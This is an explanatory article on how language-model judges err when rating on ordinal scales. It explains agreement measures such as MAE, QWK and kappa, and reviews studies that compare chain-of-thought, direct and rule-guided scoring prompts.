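# Chain-of-thought prompting and the errors language models make when rating on ordinal scales

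## Ordinal ratings, the errors judges make on them, and the prompts compared

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. LLMs follow written instructions well enough that people now use them to grade text as well as to write it. An LLM that scores texts such as student essays, news summaries or chatbot replies is called an LLM judge. LLM judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, but their scores are useful only if they are close to the scores people would give. Researchers therefore run a judge on texts that people have already scored and compare the two sets of scores.

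Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting is a common way to get better answers from a language model by asking it to write out its reasoning before it answers. It seems natural to ask a model that judges essays to do the same before it gives a score. Experiments are needed to tell whether this brings its scores closer to human ones, and the result can depend on how closeness is measured, since a prompt can improve one measure and worsen another on the same set of essays.

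### The judge, the scale and the human reference

In *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), which takes n candidate texts and returns a result R. Judging is pointwise when there is one candidate and pairwise when the judge compares two. The result is most often a score, but it can also be a ranking or a choice of the best candidate.

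That score is usually on an ordinal scale, a set of ordered levels, such as 1 to 5, that need not be equally spaced. A teacher may see a small difference between a 3 and a 4 but a very large one between a 4 and a 5. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) told their judges in one prompt that "the distance between each grade should be considered equal", which would be unnecessary if the numbers already implied equal spacing.

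Ratings of coherence or toxicity, unlike marks on a sum, have no independent answer to check them against. A coherent summary is one whose sentences fit together and are easy to follow, and the only way to find out whether it is easy to follow is to have people read it. Human ratings therefore serve as the reference, usually with several combined into one score. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, take the median of three experts' ratings, while Kucia and colleagues use whatever consensus score the dataset supplies, which may be an average or an adjudicator's ruling. People often disagree, and the choice of raters matters a great deal. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores correlated at about 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowdworkers'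 ratings of the same summaries.

### Three prompts for one essay

Take a student essay that argues for a later start to the school day, and suppose the judge has to rate its organisation. A direct-scoring prompt asks for the score alone:

> Rate the organisation of the essay below from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Reply with the number only.

A CoT prompt asks for some writing first:

> Rate the organisation of the essay below from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). First, go through the essay step by step and write down what you notice about the order of its points. Then give the number.

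A rule-guided prompt states the criteria:

> Rate the organisation of the essay below from 1 to 5. 5: every paragraph makes one point and follows from the one before. 4: the order is clear, but one or two transitions are weak. 3: a reader can follow the order, but some paragraphs repeat or wander. 2: most paragraphs could change places without loss. 1: there is no visible order. Reply with the number only.

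Score descriptions are the lines that describe what each level looks like. People can write them, or a program can derive them from texts that people have scored.

The three names describe two separate features of a prompt. "Direct" and "CoT" refer to what the judge writes, while "rule-guided" refers to what it reads. The rule-guided prompt above asks for a bare number, but it would be both CoT and rule-guided if its last sentence were replaced with the step-by-step request. Researchers do combine the two. The longest prompt in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* by Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) contains score descriptions, a step-by-step procedure and worked examples. When a combined prompt like that beats a bare one, nobody can tell from the comparison which component caused the improvement.

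Kucia and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using essays. Their "Keywords" prompt gives only the trait names and the scale, and their "Guidelines" prompt adds the full rubric. Neither includes an instruction to reason before scoring, so any difference in their results comes from the rubric.

### How a judge can miss

Errors on an ordinal scale differ in size. If human raters gave an essay a 5, a judge that rates it 4 is closer than one that rates it 1. Exact agreement, the share of texts on which the judge's rating matches the human rating, counts both errors equally. For this reason, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a benchmark with LLM judges, uses a distance-weighted measure for one of its scores.

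Judges' errors also differ in direction, with some judges harsher than people and others more lenient. Kucia and colleagues tested five open-weight models (models anyone can download) on three essay collections. Averaged over each collection, every model was harsher than the human graders under either prompt. The harshest on the 1-to-6 scale, GPT-OSS 120B with the Keywords prompt, scored 1.47 points too low on average. Two small models in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) were too lenient. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, scored 23.04 points above the human average, which accounts for most of its average miss of 27.71 points. On national school-leaving essays, marked from 0 to 27, some models were significantly lenient and others harsh, according to *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026). Two Gemini models were harsher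 than the human graders on the 9th-grade essays but not on the 12th-grade ones, so harshness can vary within a single model.

Language models also tend to overuse the middle levels of a scale. The clearest evidence comes from a study of images, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), in which models scored clock drawings, a quick test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. The 597 drawings were spread almost evenly over the six levels. GPT-5 was within one level of the human score 92 percent of the time, about as often as the best purpose-trained image model (91 percent), but its average error was larger (0.67 levels against 0.52). The language models often rated 0s as 1s and 5s as 4s. These errors affect the drawings that matter most for screening, and GPT-5 still made them when given thirty example drawings covering every level. *MAGIC* (2025) found similar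 bunching in models' scores for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, while human graders used more of the range. Written reasoning may narrow the range further.

Crowding produces ties. If a judge gives a 3 to two essays that people scored 3 and 4, no later adjustment of the scores can recover the difference. Some ties are unavoidable when hundreds of texts share five levels, but how many there are depends partly on how one derives the score from the model's output. Narayanan averages the judgement distribution, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score, and keeps the resulting fraction. Haldar and colleagues take the same average but round it to a whole number, which creates ties that the fractions would have avoided.

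### The measures

Write hᵢ for the human score of text i, jᵢ for the judge's score and n for the number of texts. The offset is the judge's average score minus the human average:

offset = (1/n) Σ (jᵢ − hᵢ)

It is negative when the judge is harsher. (Kucia and colleagues call the same quantity bias.) Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a judge can have an offset of zero and be wrong about every text. Mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs and gives the average distance in scale points:

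MAE = (1/n) Σ |jᵢ − hᵢ|

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the distances and compares them with chance:

QWK = 1 − Σ (jᵢ − hᵢ)² / [(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (jᵢ − hₖ)²]

The denominator is the total squared error expected if the judge's scores were shuffled at random among the texts. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for a judge no better than the shuffle, and negative for a judge that does worse. Because errors are squared, one error of four levels counts as much as sixteen errors of one level.

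Rank correlation ignores the levels and uses only the order. For Spearman's rho, replace each score by its rank, rᵢ for the human scores and sᵢ for the judge's, with tied texts sharing the average of the ranks they occupy. Then, with r̄ and s̄ as the mean ranks,

ρ = Σ (rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²]

Kendall's tau compares how the judge and humans order pairs of texts. It is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the number of pairs. A variant, tau-b, adjusts the divisor for ties.

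Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the disagreement among any number of raters falls below what chance would produce. Its ordinal version gives more weight to disagreements between levels that are further apart. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a misinformation benchmark, uses the convention that an alpha of 0.8 or more is reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.8 is tentative.

MAE and QWK both assume equal steps between ratings, but the steps on an ordinal scale may not be equal. Rank correlation avoids this assumption, but *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, points out that a judge that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount can still correlate highly with human ratings while differing greatly from them. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that a judge can also have a low MAE and fail to tell good work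 from poor. This happens easily when most texts deserve about the same score, since a judge can then keep its MAE low by giving every text that score.

### Three invented judges

Suppose people have scored five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three judges score the same essays.

| Judge | Scores | Exact agreement | Offset | MAE | QWK | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3/5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.875 | 0.975 |
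| B | 1, 2, 3, 5, 1 | 3/5 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| C | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/5 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.975 |

Judge A's squared errors add up to 2, and would add up to 16 on average if its scores were shuffled, so its QWK is 1 − 2/16 = 0.875. For Judge B the sums are 17 and 23, which gives a QWK of about 0.26. Of that 17, 16 comes from the best of the five essays, which Judge B rated 1. For Judge C the sums are 4 and 20, which gives a QWK of 0.80.

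Exact agreement does not distinguish Judge A from Judge B, although B gave the best essay the lowest mark on the scale. Judges A and C are indistinguishable by Spearman's rho, although C is twice as harsh. The order of B and C depends on the measure. B is well ahead on exact agreement and has the smaller offset, while C is ahead on MAE, QWK and rank correlation.

Suppose B and C are the same model under two prompts, B with direct scoring and C with CoT. Two researchers could both calculate correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about CoT. One who reports exact agreement would conclude that reasoning made the judge much worse, cutting its exact matches from three in five to one in five, while one who reports QWK would conclude that reasoning tripled the judge's agreement with people.

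Judge C's error is easier to correct than Judge B's. Adding one point to each of Judge C's scores makes them match the human scores on four essays out of five, while no constant improves Judge B's agreement by a comparable amount. Kucia and colleagues recommend this kind of correction, estimating the offset from a small set of human-scored essays. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, five essays were typically enough to detect that an offset existed.

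The same collection contains a real case in which the measures conflict. Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, first with the Keywords prompt and then with the Guidelines prompt, which includes the full rubric. With the Guidelines prompt, exact agreement rose from 7.3 to 12.5 percent, MAE improved from 1.06 to 0.95 and the offset shrank from −1.04 to −0.95, but QWK worsened from 0.203 to 0.163. The likely reason is that the judge's scores became less spread out. Their standard deviation fell from 0.54 to 0.37, while that of the human scores was 0.69. So the judge moved a little closer to the human scores on average but became worse at telling essays apart.

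### Agreement by luck

Some exact agreement is luck, and how much depends on how often each label occurs. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. QWK applies the same idea to squared distances. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on three benchmarks, about 541,000 judgements in all, and found exact agreement above kappa for every judge on every benchmark. On RewardBench, where the judge must pick the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4o reached 0.883 on exact agreement and 0.745 on kappa. With two answers in random order, chance agreement is about one half, and the formula then turns 0.883 into 0.77. Luck therefore explains most of that gap.

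Chance agreement alone does not explain the study's most striking result, a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points between exact agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which human raters could also declare a tie. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement there at about one third. At that rate, GPT-4o's exact agreement of 0.832 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.75, but they report 0.451. Their exact-agreement figure excludes the pairs that people called ties, but their kappa apparently includes them, which would account for much of the difference. Raw agreement still overstates how well a judge matches human raters, but the MT-Bench gap exaggerates how much of that overstatement is due to chance. The researchers also used pairwise judgments and suppressed or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the size of the gap should not be assumed to hold for scores on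 a 1-to-5 scale.

Raw agreement on an ordinal scale is most misleading when nearly every text has the same human score, because a judge that always gives that score will usually be right. Chance-corrected measures such as Krippendorff's alpha give no credit for this, and they fall below zero when agreement is worse than chance. Haldar and colleagues had the model Gemma 3 rate summaries from SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, on four qualities. On 320 test summaries, its alpha with the expert ratings was between 0.480 and 0.639 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.419 for fluency. The prompt may have contributed to the fluency result, because it required text without formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case.

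### The choice of scale

The range of the rating scale matters even when the texts and the judge stay the same. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100). The models did not use a thinking mode. The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which reaches 1 only if the two agree in level as well as in order.

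Over all items, the ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The order differed on some benchmarks. Agreement on MT-Bench was best on 0–10, at 0.570 against 0.517 on 0–5, and agreement on STS-B, where raters judge how similar two sentences are in meaning, was best on 0–100. Each of these benchmark figures is based on only 25 items, so small differences may well be noise. The pooled order also changed in some reruns. When Li and colleagues reran Llama and Gemini at four settings of output randomness, 0–100 came last, behind 0–10, in three of the eight combinations of model and setting. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range of the numbers more than the number of levels.

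The better-supported result is that changing the scale changes a judge's ratings in ways that rescaling does not undo. Otherwise, its scores on the three scales would agree almost perfectly once rescaled. They nearly did on MoralChoice, a set of ethical dilemmas, where the average ICC was 0.958. The average was 0.740 on MT-Bench, where the qualities being rated are vaguer.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten newer reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. They converted every score to a 1–7 scale and found that changing the scale alone shifted a judge's offset by up to 0.93 points. Most of that shift came from one scale, −3 to 3, on which the judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. The researchers suspect that the judges took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than "halfway". Without that scale, toxicity offsets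 differed by only 0.07 points on average.

Finer scales did slightly better in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data, with an MAE of 0.44 on 0–1 and 0–100 against 0.55 on 1–7 and −3 to 3. This seems to conflict with the study by Li and colleagues, where 0–5 did better than 0–100, but the two results are hard to compare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's coarse group includes the troublesome −3 to 3 scale, and their human raters used only 1–7. The graduate students in the study by Li and colleagues scored on all three scales, so a change in agreement there can come from the people as well as from the models.

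## Early claims for step-by-step rating and a test across twenty datasets

CoT prompting became known for its results on problems that take several steps and have one right answer. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 15 pencils. A model can first write "12 × 8 = 96" and then subtract 15 from the 96, rather than having to produce the answer, 81, immediately. This works because a language model generates each word based on everything it has already written. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, measured improvements of up to 66.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

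Rating also seems to involve steps. A person who grades a summary reads the article, picks out the main points, checks whether the summary covers them and then chooses a number. It was natural to expect a model to rate better if it did the same.

### A judge that writes its own instructions

Liu, Iter and colleagues applied CoT to rating in *G-Eval* (March 2023). They argued that some qualities need more guidance than a short definition, that detailed instructions take time to write by hand, and that a model can write them itself.

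In G-Eval, the researchers give the model a description of the task and a definition of one quality, such as coherence, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:". The model continues with a numbered list. For coherence, it wrote three steps: read the article and identify its main points, check whether the summary presents them clearly and in a logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The researchers then paste this list into the prompt, add an article and a summary, and end with a form marked "scores ONLY" for the model to fill in.

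The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If it assigns 0.6 to a score of 3 and 0.4 to a score of 4, the summary gets 3.4. Liu and colleagues did this to avoid the bunching and ties of whole-number scores. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they sampled twenty answers and used the frequency of each score instead.

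G-Eval's "chain of thought" is quite unlike the CoT prompt for the school essay. The model writes its steps before it has seen any summaries, then writes only a number when it scores one. This is closer to a rule-guided prompt with direct scoring, except that the model has written some of the rules. The steps even conflict with the scoring form in the prompt for judging how engaging a chatbot's reply is, where the third step is to explain the rating briefly but the form leaves no room for an explanation.

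Liu and colleagues tested the steps on SummEval by removing them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the average Spearman correlation with human ratings was reported as 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without, although the figures for the four qualities average 0.536 and 0.520. The correlation was higher with the steps for every quality, but by no more than 0.023, and the researchers reported no significance test. Removing the task description and definitions as well lowered the correlations considerably more. For consistency, the correlation fell from 0.507 to 0.493 without the steps, and to 0.421 without the task description and definitions as well. On this evidence, the human-written criteria mattered more than the steps the model derived from them.

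### Steps, explanations and the order of writing

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, doubted that differences this small meant much. They also suspected that it was a mistake to force the judge to reply with only a number. Their experiments separate giving the judge steps to read from asking it to write about the text it is rating, both of which are called CoT.

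The judge was ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and the texts were the SummEval summaries and 360 replies from a dialogue collection called Topical-Chat, two-thirds of them written by a model. For each text they averaged the ratings from twenty sampled replies. They measured agreement mainly with Pearson's r, a correlation that uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks. The correlations on SummEval were:

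| What the judge reads and writes | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.35 |
| Number only, with self-written steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 | 0.39 |
| Free reply | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.43 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.50 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.52 |

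The self-written steps significantly raised the correlation for three qualities and significantly lowered it for fluency, although Kendall's tau for fluency rose from 0.177 to 0.203. On Topical-Chat, the steps did not significantly change the correlation for three qualities and reduced it for groundedness (whether a reply rests on the facts supplied) from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, since the steps often just paraphrased the instructions the judge already had.

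Asking for an explanation did much more, and the researchers advised always asking for one. But most of the improvement over asking for only a number comes from something other than reasoning before the score. In the table, the rating-first prompt raises the mean from 0.35 to 0.50, even though a model that gives its rating first cannot base it on an explanation it has not yet written. Analysing first adds only about another 0.02, and for relevance it does worse than rating first. Part of the improvement appeared as soon as the researchers dropped the "score only" instruction, even though ChatGPT still mostly replied with just a number.

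Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation after the rating improves the rating because a model told to explain itself gives ratings that are easier to defend, and these tend to be closer to human ones. They did not test this. Averaging over sampled replies may also play a part, because twenty varied ratings give a finer average than twenty identical ones. When the researchers made the replies less random, the correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356 for the number-only prompt with steps, but hardly changed for the prompt that asked for a rating and then an explanation (0.557 to 0.548).

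The Topical-Chat results point in the same direction. Rating and then explaining raised the correlation for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.580, and for naturalness from 0.408 to 0.524. The figures for analysing first are harder to trust because the same four correlations appear in two tables, even though correlation was calculated differently for each. One set is probably a copying error.

Chiang and Lee also could not reproduce G-Eval's published correlations, even with the GPT-4 replies and code that its creators had released. The released fluency prompt used a scale of 1 to 3, although the human raters had used 1 to 5, and the released fluency replies came from a run without the steps that the model writes for itself. Liu and colleagues had reported that those steps helped most with fluency, so that result is especially doubtful.

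The faulty fluency prompt significantly lowered agreement when ChatGPT analysed the summary before rating it. Chiang and Lee think this is probably because analysis makes the model stick more closely to the stated criteria. If they are right, reasoning makes a judge more dependent on its criteria, including bad ones.

### Twenty datasets

Both of these studies used the same summaries and the same dialogue collection, and each relied on one or two OpenAI models. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested eleven models, nine of them both with and without CoT, on a much broader benchmark called JUDGE-BENCH. It combines twenty datasets with human judgements of more than 70,000 items, including translations, summaries, recipes, chatbot replies, toxic messages and written-out solutions to reasoning problems. The models date from 2024 or earlier, several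 generations behind current ones, and none is a reasoning model, so the results may not carry over to the judges in use today.

Bavaresco and colleagues used the original human raters' instructions as the prompt wherever they could. For direct scoring, they added a list of permitted answers and the sentence "Do not explain your answer." For CoT, they replaced this with "Let's think step by step" and a fixed wording for the final answer, so that a program could find it. The models had up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for their reasoning, compared with 25 or fewer for a direct answer. The CoT prompt added no criteria, which makes this a cleaner test of written reasoning than G-Eval.

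The researchers calculated Spearman's rho for graded human judgements, on scales such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, and Cohen's kappa for categorical ones, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Several datasets are divided into parts or contain both kinds of judgement, so the twenty datasets give results for fifteen sets of graded judgements and seventeen of categorical ones.

The graded sets are the ones that bear on ordinal ratings. With nine models there are 135 comparisons between the two prompts, and the published scores show CoT raising the correlation in 64 of them, lowering it in 62 and leaving it unchanged to two decimals in 9. That is about what a coin would give. The models differ a great deal, though:

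| Judge | Raised | Lowered | Unchanged | Mean rho, direct | Mean rho, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Command R | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Starling 7B | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
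| OLMo 7B | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

On average, CoT either didn't help the five judges that agreed best with people under direct scoring or made them slightly worse. GPT-4o, the best of the five, improved on one of fifteen datasets, SummEval, where its correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Testing GPT-4o only on SummEval, the benchmark earlier studies used most, would have made CoT look more helpful than it was.

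The judges that improved with CoT had started out poor, and some of their gains may have little to do with better judgement. When a model gave no usable answer, Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random one, which moves the correlation towards zero. Under direct scoring, Starling gave a usable answer for only 11 percent of the recipe ratings, and its correlation was 0.04. With CoT the correlation rose to 0.34, quite possibly because more of its answers were in the right form. Better formatting cannot explain all the gains, since Starling also improved from 0.13 to 0.35 at rating the plausibility of telephone dialogue, where 95 percent of its direct answers had been usable.

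Translation is the only kind of text where CoT clearly helped. Across the four translation sets, it raised 26 of 36 correlations and lowered 9. These are also the largest graded sets, with thousands of items each, so the differences are less likely to be due to chance than those for the 52 recipes. On English-to-German translations from 2020, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.20 to 0.39 for Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4o's correlations fell on all four sets, but only by 0.02 to 0.06.

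Even here, it is unclear whether reasoning caused the improvement. On two of the translation sets, the researchers also tried a prompt with four scored examples and no reasoning, and it helped Llama 3.1 8B about as much as CoT did. On the English-to-German set from 2023, the model reached 0.19 with the examples and 0.18 with CoT, up from 0.08. On the Chinese-to-English set, it reached 0.15 with the examples and 0.13 with CoT, up from 0.02.

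Without the translation sets, CoT raised 38 graded correlations and lowered 53. In these counts, a change of 0.01 weighs the same as a change of 0.4, and many of the small changes are surely noise. Some of the large ones are hard to explain. Mixtral 8x7B's correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on the telephone dialogues, although the model had gained so much on translation. The researchers also ran the two commercial models with direct prompts in June 2024 and with CoT prompts between October and December, and a hosted model can change in that time.

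The categorical results look worse for CoT, which raised agreement in 53 comparisons, lowered it in 91 and left it unchanged in 9. Most of that deficit comes from ROSCOE, a dataset in which people judged written-out reasoning by GPT-3. On its four categorical sets, CoT lowered agreement in 34 of 36 comparisons. On one of them, six of the nine judges ended up with a kappa between −0.2 and −0.3, which is worse than chance. When such different models all err in the same direction, the likelier cause is the wording of the question or the extraction of the answer. Outside ROSCOE, CoT raised agreement in 51 comparisons and lowered it in 57, a split almost as even as on the graded sets.

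Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that CoT does not reliably improve agreement with human judgements, and their data support this. However, because Spearman's rho ignores the levels of the ratings, the graded results show only that reasoning did not generally improve how these models ranked texts. They do not show whether it changed the offset or the size of the errors.

### Does the mathematics explanation fit?

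Bavaresco and colleagues say their result agrees with the findings of Sprague and colleagues, who studied which tasks benefit from CoT. Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answering, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. On average, CoT added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average performance was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without it.

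Their own experiments, with fourteen models and twenty datasets, had similar results. Chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy on mathematics from 22.6 to 50.2 percent, but on commonsense questions only from 74.8 to 75.7 percent. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95 percent of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

To find out why, the researchers split problems into planning (turning the question into equations or a short program) and execution (working through them). Having a plan was usually not enough. The models did much better when they also wrote out the execution step by step, and better still when a conventional program executed the plan for them. On this account, CoT helps mainly by letting a model keep track of intermediate results.

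This would plausibly apply to ratings, because deciding that a summary deserves a 4 for coherence involves no long calculation, so there are few intermediate results to lose track of. But Sprague and colleagues have little direct evidence of this, because they excluded ratings on Likert scales (ordered scales such as 1 to 5) from their literature survey. They mention three scoring studies that remained in the survey. One found large gains from CoT in scoring dialogue quality, but it used a company's private data. The other two found no improvement in essay scoring.

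JUDGE-BENCH partly tests whether any benefit of CoT in mathematics extends to rating mathematical work. Its ROSCOE data include graded ratings of GPT-3's solutions to GSM8K problems. CoT raised the correlation there for three judges, lowered it for four and left two unchanged, so mathematical subject matter alone does not seem to be enough for CoT to help. The stronger models had limited room for improvement because they were already at about 0.8 with direct scoring. It may also matter that the solution is already written out, so the judge can follow the steps without producing them.

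LLMBar supports the explanation better. It is a categorical dataset in which one of two outputs follows an instruction and the other does not. In its adversarial half, the wrong output is designed to look attractive. On this half, CoT raised Llama 3.1 70B's kappa from 0.46 to 0.92 and GPT-4o's from 0.58 to 0.67. A model can check an output against an instruction piece by piece, much as it would do a calculation. Five weaker models got worse with CoT on the same items, and four of them were already below chance without it, so CoT helps only when the task suits step-by-step work and the model can do the steps.

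The account by Sprague and colleagues therefore explains fairly well why CoT brought no general improvement in ratings. It does not explain why small models improved at rating translations, which involves no more calculation than rating summaries. Nor does it explain why GPT-4o lost a little agreement on ten of the fifteen graded sets, because having nothing to calculate would make written reasoning useless but not, by itself, harmful.

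## Chain-of-thought against rules learned from human scores

A judge that reasons before scoring needs criteria. If the prompt contains none, the judge has to make up its own, and it may make up different ones for the next text, so written reasoning could make its scores worse. In *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators*, Meng and Mao (2025) had Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model, propose criteria for student essays and then score the essays by them. Across 600 responses, the criteria varied widely, and the scores were inconsistent even where the criterion was the same. To address this, Meng and Mao extracted a fixed set of criteria from texts that people had already scored, then compared judges that used these criteria with judges that used direct scoring or CoT.

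### Searching for rules

Meng and Mao define a scoring rule as a set of aspects, such as organisation or word choice, each with its own score descriptions. There are too many possible rules to try them all, so they use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of options and mostly explores the branches that have done well so far.

A language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, writes a pool of candidate aspects with score descriptions. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one aspect from the pool at each step. To test a rule, DeepSeek takes texts from a set of 200 that people have scored and scores them on one aspect at a time. The program then averages the aspect scores, so an essay with a 4 for organisation and a 3 for word choice gets 3.5. The rule's reward is the agreement between these averages and the human scores, measured by QWK for essays. The program keeps the scores for each aspect,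 so testing a rule with one more aspect takes only one more round of scoring.

At every fork, the program follows the branch i with the highest value of

UCTᵢ = Wᵢ/Nᵢ + C · √(2 ln Nₚ / Nᵢ)

where Wᵢ is the total reward the branch has collected, Nᵢ the number of visits to it and Nₚ the number of visits to its parent. The first term is the branch's average reward. The second is a bonus for branches the search has rarely tried, and C sets how large that bonus is. Once a rule has reached its maximum size (six aspects for essays), the search stops adding aspects and starts rewriting them, with a smaller C. DeepSeek makes the score descriptions for one aspect either stricter or more lenient. If a rule produces essay scores that are too low, a more lenient wording should earn a higher reward and survive.

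The published prompt for making a description stricter tells the model that the same text "should receive a higher score", just as the prompt for making it more lenient does. This may be a copying error in the appendix. If the experiment used that wording, the search was poorly equipped to correct a judge that scored too generously.

The learned rules look quite ordinary, and a teacher could have written the essay rules without seeing any scored essays. For essay organisation, a 5 or 6 requires a logical structure and smooth transitions, a 3 or 4 requires a basic structure with uneven transitions, and a 1 or 2 means the essay lacks structure. For product reviews, the search selected two aspects, positive sentiment and the reviewer's satisfaction.

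Meng and Mao also gave the search a lot of help. For essays, they supplied the six aspects of an existing human rubric, and the model added four more. The best rules used five aspects, all from the human rubric, which a random choice of five out of ten would do only 2.4 percent of the time. For summaries, the pool held just the four qualities that SummEval's raters had scored, so the search could only choose among those and adjust their strictness. The human scores therefore influence the judge only by determining which aspects and wordings are kept. The finished rule contains no scored examples and no information about how often people give each score.

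### Two ways of using the rules

Chain-of-Rule prompting needs no training. Meng and Mao drop rules that appeared very rarely in the search, keep the five with the highest average reward, and put one of these, chosen at random, into the prompt. The judge must write a brief analysis and a score for each aspect, then an overall score. In the terms used for the school essay, this prompt is both rule-guided and CoT.

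The alternative is to train the judge. Meng and Mao took Qwen2.5-7B and applied reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to the same prompt and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Each prompt contains two texts and a list of aspects from the best rules. The model picks the aspects it will use, gives them weights, writes an analysis and scores both texts. Its reward has two parts. Write s₁ and s₂ for the model's scores, s₁* and s₂* for the human scores and R for the range of the scale. The order reward is 1 if the model puts the two texts in the same order as people did, and −1 otherwise. The accuracy reward is

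Σ (1 − 2|sᵢ − sᵢ*| / R)

summed over the two texts.

Suppose people scored two essays 5 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 6, so that R is 5. A model that answers 4 and 2 is one level too low on both. Its accuracy reward is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and its order reward is 1, for a total of 2.2. A model that answers 4 and 4 is also one level off on both essays and gets the same accuracy reward, but its order reward is −1 because it tied two essays that people scored differently, so its total is 0.2. This training therefore penalises crowding of scores that MAE alone would not detect. A further term in the objective limits how far the trained model drifts from the original.

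### Results on four tasks

The judge had four tasks: scoring American school essays from the public ASAP collection, scoring how relevant one scientific paper is to another in Relish, assigning star ratings to Amazon product reviews, and rating the SummEval summaries, with the four quality ratings averaged into one. The SummEval test set had 800 texts and the others had 1,200 each. For Relish, Meng and Mao report mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when relevant papers come nearer the top of the list. For the Amazon reviews, lower reported numbers mean better performance.

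| Judge | Prompt | Essays, QWK | Essays, tau | Papers, mAP | Reviews, MAE | Summaries, rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Direct | 0.286 | 0.298 | 0.291 | 1.21 | 0.401 |
| Qwen-7B | CoT | 0.122 | 0.231 | 0.293 | 1.18 | 0.398 |
| Qwen-7B | Chain-of-Rule | 0.316 | 0.325 | 0.293 | 1.20 | 0.456 |
| Qwen-32B | Direct | 0.131 | 0.235 | 0.294 | 1.212 | 0.546 |
| Qwen-32B | CoT | 0.071 | 0.223 | 0.287 | 1.119 | 0.569 |
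| Qwen-32B | Chain-of-Rule | 0.163 | 0.258 | 0.319 | 1.123 | 0.600 |
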